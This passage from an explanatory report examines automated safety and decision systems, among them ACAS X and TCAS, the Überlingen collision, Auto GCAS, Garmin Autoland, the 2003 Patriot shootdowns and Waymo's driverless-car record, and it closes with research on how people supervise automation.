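Here s is the current state, a is an action, t is the number of time steps left, C is the immediate cost of the action, and P is the probability that it leads to state s′. J_t(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with t steps left. J_0(s) is the cost of a collision if the aircraft are too close and zero otherwise. The computer uses these values to calculate J_1 for every state, then J_2, and so on.

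A simplified two-step example, with invented numbers, shows how the recursion determines when to wait. A collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.01. If the paths are converging at the last step, the risk of collision is 20% without an advisory and 5% with one, so issuing an advisory is better, with an expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. If the paths are diverging, the penalty is zero. One step earlier, it is still uncertain whether the paths will converge or diverge. An advisory at that point leaves a collision risk of 0.2%.

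| Chance that the paths converge | Cost of an advisory | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of an advisory now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.012 | Wait |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.012 | Advisory now |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.022 | Wait |

The last two rows differ only in the cost of an advisory. People set that cost, and doubling it changes the machine's behaviour in the same physical situation. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) aim for logic that is suitable and acceptable in operation as well as safe, so the cost has to reflect how many interruptions pilots and controllers will tolerate. The engineers of ACAS X, rather than the system itself, decide how many needless climbs are worth one prevented collision, and they make this strategic judgement years before the flight.

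This optimisation is done before flight, and the aircraft's computer only looks up the current state in the finished table of costs. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that noisy sensors leave the true state uncertain. The computer therefore weights each action's costs in several possible states by the probabilities of those states and picks the action with the lowest total.

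The method works because the state has few variables. If each of five variables takes 30 values, the table has about 24 million entries. Three more such variables would multiply that by 27,000. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Collision Avoidance Using Partially Controlled Markov Decision Processes*, name this exponential growth as the main obstacle to applying the method more widely. Describing a busy street would take far more variables than describing a pair of aircraft.

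Early versions of the optimisation also assumed that pilots always respond to an advisory in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when they don't, so they include the pilot's response among the uncertain events in the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows airliners to carry ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in place of the latest TCAS. An aircraft with one system can coordinate with an aircraft that has the other.

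### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two. The Swiss controller responsible for both was working at two screens, with his phones and part of his warning equipment out of service.

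The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Within seconds, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down, according to the transcript in the appendices to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigator. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the controller repeated his instruction after 14 seconds and the crew acknowledged it. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before impact, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

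Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advice would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, TCAS would have separated them. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction.

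Conflicts of this kind had happened before. John Law, who managed EUROCONTROL's work on collision avoidance, was preparing a safety bulletin about them when the aircraft collided. The bulletin, *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), describes seven incidents, five of which became more dangerous because crews did not respond properly to an advisory. In the first, a controller had given an instruction opposite to the advisory. The BFU's investigators found that the international rules on what pilots should do were ambiguous. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they most strongly criticised Skyguide, which employed the controller on duty during the collision, for its training and safety management.

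The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these rules, then made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller's instruction contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The advisory takes priority because TCAS coordinates its advice to the two crews and has newer data than a controller's radar screen. Engineers also changed the software so that the current version of TCAS can reverse its advisories in more situations where one crew manoeuvres against its advisory and the two aircraft descend or climb together.

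### Automatic pull-ups and emergency braking

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a controllable aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness or misjudged their height. In the F-16 and F-35, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over without waiting for the pilot to respond. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which a pull-up would clear the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

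In May 2016, a pilot from an allied air force fainted during a training manoeuvre in an F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The count of rescues is firmer evidence than this projection, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance without the system.

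In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, so the true failure rate under similar conditions is probably below 0.2%. Neither organisation gives a rate for nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up when the pilot does not need it to. These matter because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. They should be rare because the system waits until the last moment, by which time an alert pilot will usually have pulled up.

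Automatic emergency braking in cars uses the same calculation as TCAS, distance divided by closing speed, but a driver can also avoid a crash by steering. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h, so it has to start braking 0.9 and 1.7 seconds respectively before it would hit a stationary car. Steering around the car takes roughly a second at either speed. At 100 km/h, software that brakes early enough to stop will therefore sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer. If it waits until the driver no longer has time to steer, it can only reduce the speed of the impact.

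IIHS researchers found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had about 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models without them. Crashes with pedestrians fell by about 27%, but there was no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night, where the sensors have more trouble detecting people. False alarms are more serious in cars than in aircraft, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash with the car behind. US regulators have investigated complaints that Hondas braked hard with nothing in front of them.

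### Garmin Autoland

If the pilot of a small aircraft can't continue, Garmin's Autoland system chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts what it is doing to controllers and other pilots, lands and stops the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses the airport based on factors such as distance, weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. The FAA certified it for its first three aircraft types in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

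Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Without extra oxygen, people at that height can become confused and then pass out within minutes. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and Garmin confirmed that Autoland made the landing (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

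Two pilots let Garmin's Autoland system land their King Air after a pressurization problem, according to a correction from the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). Both had put on oxygen masks, and the system's emergency descent mode had come on automatically. Early reports that the pilot had been incapacitated were wrong. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* adds that the pilots were confused at first, then chose to monitor the system because conditions were difficult.

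So the landing is good evidence that Autoland can choose a runway and reach it in a real emergency. It is weaker evidence of how Autoland would perform with an unconscious crew, because two conscious pilots could have intervened at any point. Autoland also selects only from runways in a database, so it could not choose to land on a river, as the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 did on the Hudson.

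### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an interception. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

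Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been a warhead, whereas Patriot operates in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

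The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and reflected what Iraq had.

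The battery crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not respond to their electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified it, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's computer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

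The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence, within the rules, and killed the two crew members aboard the Tornado.

After this, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had checked the target again. This precaution failed in the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired immediately. The interceptor had no ballistic missile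 to find, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and it shot down the aircraft and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight, and his evidence about earlier decisions supports him. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. According to Hawley, the board also criticised the training and judged that crews with so little preparation should not have been operating such a deadly weapon.

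Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that a low error rate per flight still made up a large share of Patriot's engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. US Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

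The Board recommended more operator control, better IFF and better links between air defence systems. Hawley agrees that operators need more control, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, since they must stay vigilant for long periods and then decide within a minute. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval. Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles. The restriction did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq fired no more of them.

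People can also misidentify aircraft. Three US F-15Es came down over Kuwait in March 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter is suspected of shooting them down. The 2003 cases therefore don't prove that people would have done better with the same information.

### What separates the successes from the failure

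| System | What it has to establish | Main source of information | Cost of acting needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS and ACAS X | Where another aircraft is heading | Replies from its transponder | A short climb or descent |
| Auto GCAS | Whether the flight path meets the ground | Stored terrain map and the aircraft's own position | An interrupted manoeuvre |
| Emergency braking | Whether the car will hit something | Radar and cameras | Hard braking, and possibly a crash from behind |
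| Garmin Autoland | Which runway is suitable and within reach | Airport database, satellite position and weather reports | An unnecessary landing |
| Patriot | What an object is and which side it belongs to | Flight profile and IFF replies | The death of a friendly crew |

Neither time pressure nor the degree of automation explains the difference. Auto GCAS acts within seconds and without human approval, while the Patriot crew had a minute and fired on the Tornado after checking what they could.

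The harm done by a mistake explains more of the difference between TCAS and Patriot. Suppose acting prevents a harm of size M if the threat is real and causes a harm of size F if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real threat exceeds F / (F + M). If a needless climb is a hundredth as bad as a collision, that threshold is about 1%, so a collision-avoidance system can be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. Killing a friendly crew is about as bad as losing a Patriot crew, which puts the threshold near 50%. Patriot therefore had to classify threats far more reliably than TCAS does, using evidence that was harder to interpret.

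The effect of missing information also differed. If a transponder fails, TCAS does nothing, and the crew and the controller still have their usual means of keeping aircraft apart. When the Tornado's IFF failed, the lack of a reply counted as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. A human operator could have corrected this only with information the software lacked, from sources such as a flight plan or a call to headquarters. The battery was missing communications equipment, which cut it off from most of those sources.

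## Tactical decisions in open traffic: driverless cars

A car at a city junction may have thirty people and vehicles around it, and unlike the aircraft that TCAS tracks, they don't report their positions. A table like that of ACAS X is impractical, so a driverless car makes a plan for its current situation and replaces it several times a second.

### From sensors to steering

Many driverless cars divide driving into four steps. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object could be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Mechanical control then operates the steering, motor and brakes so that the car follows the path.

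The unprotected left turn is one of the harder routine manoeuvres. Where people drive on the right, a driver turning left on a green light without an arrow has to judge whether a gap in the oncoming traffic is long enough to cross. Suppose a driverless car is waiting in the middle of the junction to make this turn.

As a driverless car prepares to turn across oncoming traffic, its cameras detect the colour of the traffic light and the indicators of other cars. Its lidar, a laser scanner, measures distances from the time each pulse takes to return, and its radar measures how fast objects are approaching. The software detects an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h, 80 metres from the point where the two cars' paths cross, and a pedestrian standing beside the street that the driverless car is about to enter. A van waiting to turn the other way blocks the view of a second oncoming lane, so the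 software must treat that lane as possibly occupied.

The turning car needs to travel 14 metres to clear the first oncoming lane. Accelerating from rest at 2 metres per second squared, it takes 3.7 seconds. Whether that is fast enough depends on the other driver:

| What the oncoming car does | When it reaches the crossing point | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | After 5.8 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
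| Accelerates at 2 metres per second squared | After 4.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Brakes at 2 metres per second squared | Never (it stops after 48 metres) | No conflict |

Prediction assigns a probability to each of these. If the light has just turned yellow, the other driver is more likely to accelerate. The planner compares several options, such as going now, creeping forward or waiting, and adds up penalties for collision risk, hard braking and delay. It also has to allow for the pedestrian, who may step out during the turn and force the car to stop in the oncoming lane. Creeping forward gives the sensors a view past the van. As with the penalty for an advisory in ACAS X, people decide how to weigh these penalties, or choose the data from which the software learns the weights. If they give too much weight to risk, the car will wait at the junction until the light turns red.

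Once the planner has chosen a path, feedback loops like those in stability control keep the car on it. The other three steps continue during the turn, so if the oncoming car speeds up, the planner can still stop the driverless car before it enters the oncoming car's lane.

In a learned end-to-end system, one neural network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla has used this approach since 2024. Four-step systems also use neural networks, often in every step, but people define what each step passes to the next. A list of objects and speeds leaves out details such as a driver's wave, which an end-to-end network can use if they help.

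A single network is harder to diagnose after a mistake than software with separate steps, where engineers can check whether it missed an oncoming car, misjudged the car's speed or accepted too small a gap. A single network also has no one place to add a rule such as stopping for school buses. Developers can add a separate check that rejects dangerous paths, but that check has to detect some of the vehicle's surroundings itself.

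### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most evidence on how well such systems drive. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page. They drove 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

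Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It plots 95% confidence intervals on its charts. The intervals below come from a Poisson calculation on the crash counts, which treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
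|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The more serious doubts are about the human benchmark, which Waymo's own researchers built. They published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires of all operators, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

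The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight it towards the neighbourhoods where the company's cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the total. They assume that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

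The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cannot compare itself directly with sober, attentive drivers because it has no mileage figures for them. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Vehicle age seems to matter little. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people.

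Another complication is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

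The size of the reduction varies considerably by city. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo acknowledges that how often people report crashes may vary by place, which could explain some of the spread in the human rate. The statistical interval therefore understates the uncertainty in San Francisco's 90% reduction, though even the smallest reduction, in Los Angeles, is 65%.

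Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. These include crashes during the left turns across traffic described above. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% lower and make up almost half of those that remain. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, although stopping unexpectedly makes that more likely. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

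Few other operators offer comparable figures. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxi service had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car by 3 September 2026. At the human crash rate for Austin, where the service began, one would expect about three injury crashes in a million miles and a 16% chance of a serious one, so even a perfect record would not yet reveal much about Tesla's risk of serious crashes. Nuro, another developer, told a US senator in a March 2026 letter that it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of fault, so the two records are not directly comparable.

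*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that reported crashes to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage data but cannot show who crashes less often. Raw crash counts can also mislead because they don't account for mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

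### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage settles little about them. If a system causes deaths at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of driving N miles without one is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λN)

Human driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A system with the same death rate per mile, λ, would have a 5% chance of driving N miles without a death when e^(−λN) = 0.05, which gives N = ln 20 / λ, or about 250 million miles. A system that drives this far without a death is therefore no more dangerous than human drivers, with 95% confidence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The required distance would be 272 million miles at the lower rate and 214 million at the higher.

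Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the system is no worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

Waymo's record of more than 250 million miles includes a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison that leaves it out must also leave similar crashes out of the figure for human drivers. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw a conclusion about deaths and reports them only together with serious injuries. Serious injuries are about 17 times as common as deaths, so differences show up much sooner when the two are combined.

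Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If a system's true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in early 2026, this would take about 24 years.

The formula also assumes a constant rate. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, and an update can suddenly change how the cars drive. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. So the 250 million miles figure is better treated as a minimum, and a new version needs other evidence, such as simulation, before it carries passengers.

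### School buses, closed lanes and dark traffic lights

Many of Waymo's documented failures in 2025 and 2026 caused no collision, so they hardly affect its crash record. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos in the first months of that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

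Waymo installed new software by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the fix. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, since the period after it was much longer and the fleet was growing.

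A power cut caused a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut electricity to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service.

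In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for driving into floodwater and, two weeks later, suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities during extreme weather, according to SFist (2026). The next day it stopped using freeways, after finding at least 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, some cars failed to detect the closure signs, which is a failure of perception, while others gave priority to avoiding different hazards, which is a failure of planning.

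Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and returned to freeways in Phoenix on 29 July. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department described three more entries into construction zones near Burlingame and a car that tried to pass a police cruiser slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, though The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.

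One of these recalls concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy for it. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal but then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

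In most of these cases, something temporary had changed what the road normally permits. A green light doesn't mean go when an officer is holding up a hand, and a lane that was open yesterday may have workers in it today. Waymo's cars are very good at tracking where things are and how they are moving, which is mainly what they need to avoid a collision. But to obey a stop arm, they have to know what it means, and they often have few examples to learn from. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities keeps exposing its cars to situations they aren't prepared for.

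In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The NTSB and NHTSA are investigating. They will have to judge whether 17 mph was too fast for a street with children about, which depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on how quickly the car reacted.

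### What remote staff do

Driverless cars still get help from people in distant offices. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In remote assistance, a person usually answers a question or suggests a path while the car's software continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, a person controls the car through a video link.

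Waymo's staff handle requests from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, they do not watch cars continuously or drive them, and they answer within seconds. Most of the time the software resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of the reply it had never used the tool outside training.

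Other companies differ in how much control they give staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, does not let staff drive them, and a truck that gets no reply from staff has to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can approve a manoeuvre outside the software's normal limits if the software proposes it. Tesla's staff can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph.

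All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, but Waymo's staffing limits how much of the driving they could do. In February 2026 it had about 70 people on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles a week. Even working without a pause, those 70 people could have spent at most 11 seconds on each mile, and a mile of city driving takes two or three minutes. So remote staff cannot be doing most of the driving. They could still be making an important decision every few miles, and only the companies have the figures to check this.

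Markey's office emphasises communication delays. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US staff and 250 milliseconds to its staff in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. Delay matters less for advice, because the car's feedback loops keep running without it. The car can also usually wait a few seconds for an answer about a stationary obstacle.

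Wrong advice is a more serious problem. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The companies told Markey that their software rejects unsafe suggestions. That is plausible when a suggested path would hit a cyclist the sensors have detected. In Austin, though, the software had requested human help because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had no good basis for rejecting the answer. A human check adds little protection if the person is careless and the software cannot independently detect the error.

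### Which decisions people still make

Within their operating domain, Waymo's cars now make nearly all tactical driving decisions, such as when to turn, change lanes, give way and pull over, though they occasionally receive advice. As of late November 2026, that domain consists of mapped areas of US cities and excludes freeways. Waymo's crash comparison covers five of these areas, none of which gets much snow.

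A driverless car can easily check whether it is inside the mapped area, but it is much harder for it to detect that a street is too flooded to enter or that a lane was closed that morning. After the software failed to set limits in these cases, people set them by suspending service in a city or on a type of road. California's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lets officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency and requires any car already inside to leave.

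The passenger still decides where to go. Waymo decides which cities to serve, but in California it needs the state's permission. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to the state's November 2025 approval of a larger domain that included San Diego and Sacramento.

People also decide how much risk is acceptable. Waymo sets criteria each software release must meet before it carries passengers, and regulators can disagree with the result. Waymo called the November recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and noted that the freeway incidents injured nobody. California's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from freeways. The city crash record excludes freeways, so it could not settle that disagreement. The two sides also differed over how long to let the cars keep driving on freeways while Waymo looked for a fix.

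## People supervising automated systems

The driver of a car with SAE Level 2 automation has to watch the car steer and brake, and correct it at once if it makes a mistake, whereas a passenger in a Waymo has nothing to supervise. Airline pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have done similar supervisory work for decades. Psychologists have studied how switching from doing a task to watching a machine do it affects people's attention and skill.

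### Bainbridge's argument

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Operators need practice to take over well from an automatic system. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Without practice, people lose in particular their sense of when and how strongly to correct, which they need to keep a feedback loop stable. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore handle the process like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over,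 because something has usually gone wrong.

An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to act within seconds has had no such preparation. Automation also puts long-term knowledge of the plant at risk, because people acquire it by controlling the plant and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills.

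Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task when the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough.

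Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot counteracted the resulting turn until it reached its limit, and the crew lost control and fell thousands of feet before recovering. This was a China Airlines flight in 1985, though Kaber and Endsley give a different airline and year. A crew flying by hand would have felt much earlier that the aircraft was pulling to one side.

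Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Her paper contains little data, but it leads to the testable prediction that the more of a task a machine does, the worse people will perform when it stops.

### Experiments on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system's role ranged over five levels, from giving no help to making every decision. When it failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts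 meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution.

A person who monitors a task instead of doing it can lose awareness and skill, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Overtrust contributes to it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for them. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges missed very few failures, so the misses were partly due to attention given to other tasks.

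Kaber and Endsley compared ten degrees of automation by having 30 students play a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students had to eliminate the boxes before they got there, but there were too many to eliminate them all. In the trials that tested failures, the automation stopped three times in ten minutes, for a minute each time.
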